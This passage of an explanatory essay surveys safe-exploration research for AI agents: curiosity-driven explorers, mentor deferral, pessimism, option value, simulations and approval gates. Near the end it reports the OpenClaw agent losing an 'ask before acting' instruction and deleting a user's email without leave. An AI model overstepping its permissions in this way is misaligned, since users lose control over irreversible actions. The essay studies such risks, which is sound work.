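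A planner that maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs has no such guarantee, and it may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a known option gives a reward of 0.5 a round. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 a round from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50 per cent chance to the date never coming and a 25 per cent chance to it having already come. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second option once at the start raises the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the date will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, less than the known option, so the agent never tries again. Its learning is incomplete, but it also avoids repeating a dangerous experiment for ever, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

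### An agent that explores out of curiosity

A year earlier, the same three researchers had introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019). They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, when nobody had known whether any agent could be.

Inq assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. The *information gain* from an observation is

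Σ w′ log(w′/w),

where w and w′ are an environment's probability before and after the observation, and the sum runs over all environments. If two environments are equally likely and a test settles which is real, the gain is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If Inq is already 99 per cent sure, it expects to gain only about 0.08 bits from the test.

For each number of steps m, Inq finds the *expedition* of that length with the highest expected information gain. It takes the expedition's next action with probability

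min[1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain],

where η is a constant. It may also continue expeditions that it began earlier. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Inq's starting beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so the expected gain shrinks and exploration becomes rarer. By then Inq can accurately predict the results of any plan over a given number of steps, and its value approaches the best possible.

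Inq explores to earn reward, unlike the curious AI that Musk proposed, but its exploration formula does not account for danger. Inq is as likely to undertake an expedition with a 10 per cent chance of destroying it as a harmless one that would teach it as much.

### The value of keeping an option

Economists reached a related conclusion about irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, asked when to destroy something irreplaceable.

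Suppose a firm owns a woodland site. Building on it now yields 10, and building a year later yields 9. If it stays woodland, the site is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing, and the firm will learn which after a year.

| Choice | If the woodland is worth 16 | If it is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, then build regardless | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Never build | 16 | 0 | 8 |
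| Wait, learn, then choose | 16 | 9 | 12.5 |

A firm that ignored the chance to learn would build now, since 10 is more than 9 or 8. But the firm does better to wait, keep the woodland if it turns out to be worth 16 and build otherwise, which is worth 12.5. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 9 to 12.5, and the 3.5 difference is the *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a tax on building that leads a firm that ignores learning to the right choice. The tax reduces the value of building now to 6.5, which is less than the 9 from waiting without learning. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* instead subtracts the value of the best choice the firm could commit to today, 10, from 12.5 and gets 2.5. Under both definitions, the firm should wait.

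Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. If the chance that the woodland is worth 16 were below 1 in 7, the firm should build now. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that delaying climate policy avoids spending that governments could not recover, but allows warming that they could not undo. When the choice is how much to build, uncertainty doesn't always favour building less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does so in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people care strongly about keeping their consumption steady over time.

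Few studies have measured how much the option to learn matters in practice, and their results are mixed. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that the option to learn justified more conservation, but mattered much less than how people valued the forest in the first place. In a small survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, the price people put on losing a year's chance to learn was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

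Unlike the woodland firm, which learns by waiting, a factory learns about an untried process mainly by running it. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the case for doing some development is stronger when information comes only from development. In their example, an oil company has to drill to find out what is there. The decision then depends on how much the company learns from a small amount of drilling. If a month's trial on one line reveals as much as converting the whole plant, the factory should run the trial and keep its other lines as they are.

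### Leaving new things to a mentor

Some researchers have tried to limit exploration by giving the agent a mentor, either a person or an existing system that they trust. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting the mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more often it hands over control. They proved that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it hands over control in any given round falls to zero.

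Mentee, an agent that can hand moves over to a mentor, was tested on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over about 7 per cent of its moves and earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee may still walk into danger when it isn't exploring, if its beliefs about an unfamiliar situation are wrong.

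Cohen and Hutter (2020) made the agent's own plans more cautious in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks possible worlds by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose the old factory process pays 1 a month, and the controller assigns a 90 per cent chance that the new one pays 3, an 8 per cent chance that it pays 2 and a 2 per cent chance that it wrecks the plant. With β at 0.95, the controller keeps the first two possibilities, so the worst case is 2 and it runs the trial. With β at 0.99, it keeps all three and does not run the trial.

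If the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, the agent may let the mentor choose. This agent, too, eventually does at least as well as the mentor while deferring to the mentor less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent can be made very unlikely to cause any event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models of the world to represent.

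The proof uses an imaginary world identical to the real one except that the event ends all reward. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used the same device to trap an agent, but here it is a safeguard. If w is the probability that the agent first assigns to the imaginary world, the agent's chance of ever being the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w. This bound can be weak when w is small. If w is one in a million, the bound guarantees a chance of at most 1 per cent only if β is at least 0.99999999.

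The protection applies to every unprecedented event, good or bad. Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty". The agent can still beat its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. But a factory that relied on such an agent would need a person to try each new process first. The calculation is also impossible in practice except with very simple models of the world.

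Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked how much help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe. They multiply its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get its chance of avoiding one throughout. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe in every round has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 rounds. They proved that in the worst case, even with a mentor who never makes a mistake, an agent must either ask for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

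If the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, and an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, then the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both fall to zero over time. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result from safety to reward, in worlds with infinitely many situations and no resets.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. After T rounds, the bound on the average shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

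All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so none of them ensures discoveries that the mentor would never make. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a stronger guarantee for a finite list of possible worlds. According to Plaut and colleagues, its agent can approach the best possible reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, however unusual it is.

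### Simulations, minimum criteria and approval

Designers can also let an agent explore freely in a simulation, where a crash does no damage. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, expected many near-term risks to come from moving designs out of simulation, because designs that work there can fail in reality. They proposed studying the problem with two simulations, a rough one for training and a more accurate one in place of the real world. This is cheaper than building robots but can't reveal faults that both simulations share. A simulation can also hide discoveries, because a process that depends on an effect missing from the simulation will look useless.

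A *minimum criterion* is a test that every candidate must pass, however new it is. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) suggests building safety limits into search methods that already use such criteria. It also suggests keeping the search close to behaviour known to be safe and limiting how much each new result may differ from the last. How much the search loses depends on the limit. The filter that Gomes and colleagues tested removed candidates that made little progress, and so lost the routes to the goal in highly deceptive mazes. A filter that removes only dangerous candidates would keep unpromising stepping stones, but it would lose any discovery that can be reached only through a dangerous one. Staying close to known behaviour excludes more, because it rules out distant options even if they are safe.

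Checking a criterion after a trial is too late if the trial itself does the harm. Ecoffet and colleagues call the problem of finding good candidates without ever running catastrophic ones *selective discovery*, and they propose tests for it. In one, a search would fill certain cells of a MAP-Elites archive without ever finding good solutions for a list of forbidden cells. In a simpler one, novelty search would find as many behaviours as possible without ever crashing a robot into a wall. These tests are only proposals, so they don't show how much novelty a safe search would lose.

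*Human approval* takes time. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work. It therefore makes more sense to let the search run freely inside a closed environment and ask for approval only before an irreversible step.

Approval also requires a person to recognise the danger. Cohen and colleagues argue that a harmful series of actions may be so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would never take it, yet the mentor may not see the danger when an agent proposes it. Asking the mentor what to do is then safer than asking for permission, but it gives up more novelty because the agent never tries its own idea.

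The requirement for approval must also remain in force while the agent works. Sheth and colleagues describe a user who told OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts, to ask before acting. When the agent compressed its record of the conversation to save space, it lost that instruction and began deleting the user's email. The user couldn't stop it remotely. A control outside the agent, such as an email account that deletes nothing without the user's confirmation, would not have depended on the agent's memory.

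### Is open-ended AI a special danger?

Designers of open-ended systems influence the results only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, but people pursue food and sex for their own sake and use birth control. The researchers think much of what is worthwhile in human life came from people going beyond what evolution rewarded, so they don't see this gap as simply a fault. The same freedom in an AI system could produce goals that its designers would hate.

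Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, and they disagree with anyone who thinks the outcome of an open-ended process is obvious. People can sometimes steer what such a process produces, as when breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and researchers bred tame foxes in 30 generations. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest damaged the ecology without affecting the pest.

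Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety test done today reveals little about an open-ended system, because its later results will be harder to predict than the ones people tested. They also claim that such a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety at once, and that improving any two must worsen the third. Growing unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness, but unpredictable results, such as ever more intricate wallpaper patterns, aren't always dangerous. The trade-off is plausible for a system that already uses the best available methods, but other systems could improve on all three with a better simulator. As evidence of the trade-off, Sheth and colleagues cite OpenClaw, whose registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Safety can therefore lag behind fast growth, but this case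 doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

Sheth and colleagues answer several objections. One is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control, to which they reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in open-ended ones. They accept that open-ended search can make other systems safer by finding their weaknesses, but say the search needs safety work of its own. Some critics think limits will either fail or destroy what makes these systems useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly, although their opening statement calls for dealing with the risks "before further development".

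Supporters of open-ended AI also accept that the risks are serious. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), in which Hughes and colleagues set out their definition, treats solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any system worth building. But it argues that safety research should proceed alongside development, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. That is reasonable for a system in a closed simulation, where researchers can study its failures and start again, but much harder to defend for one that can already take irreversible actions.
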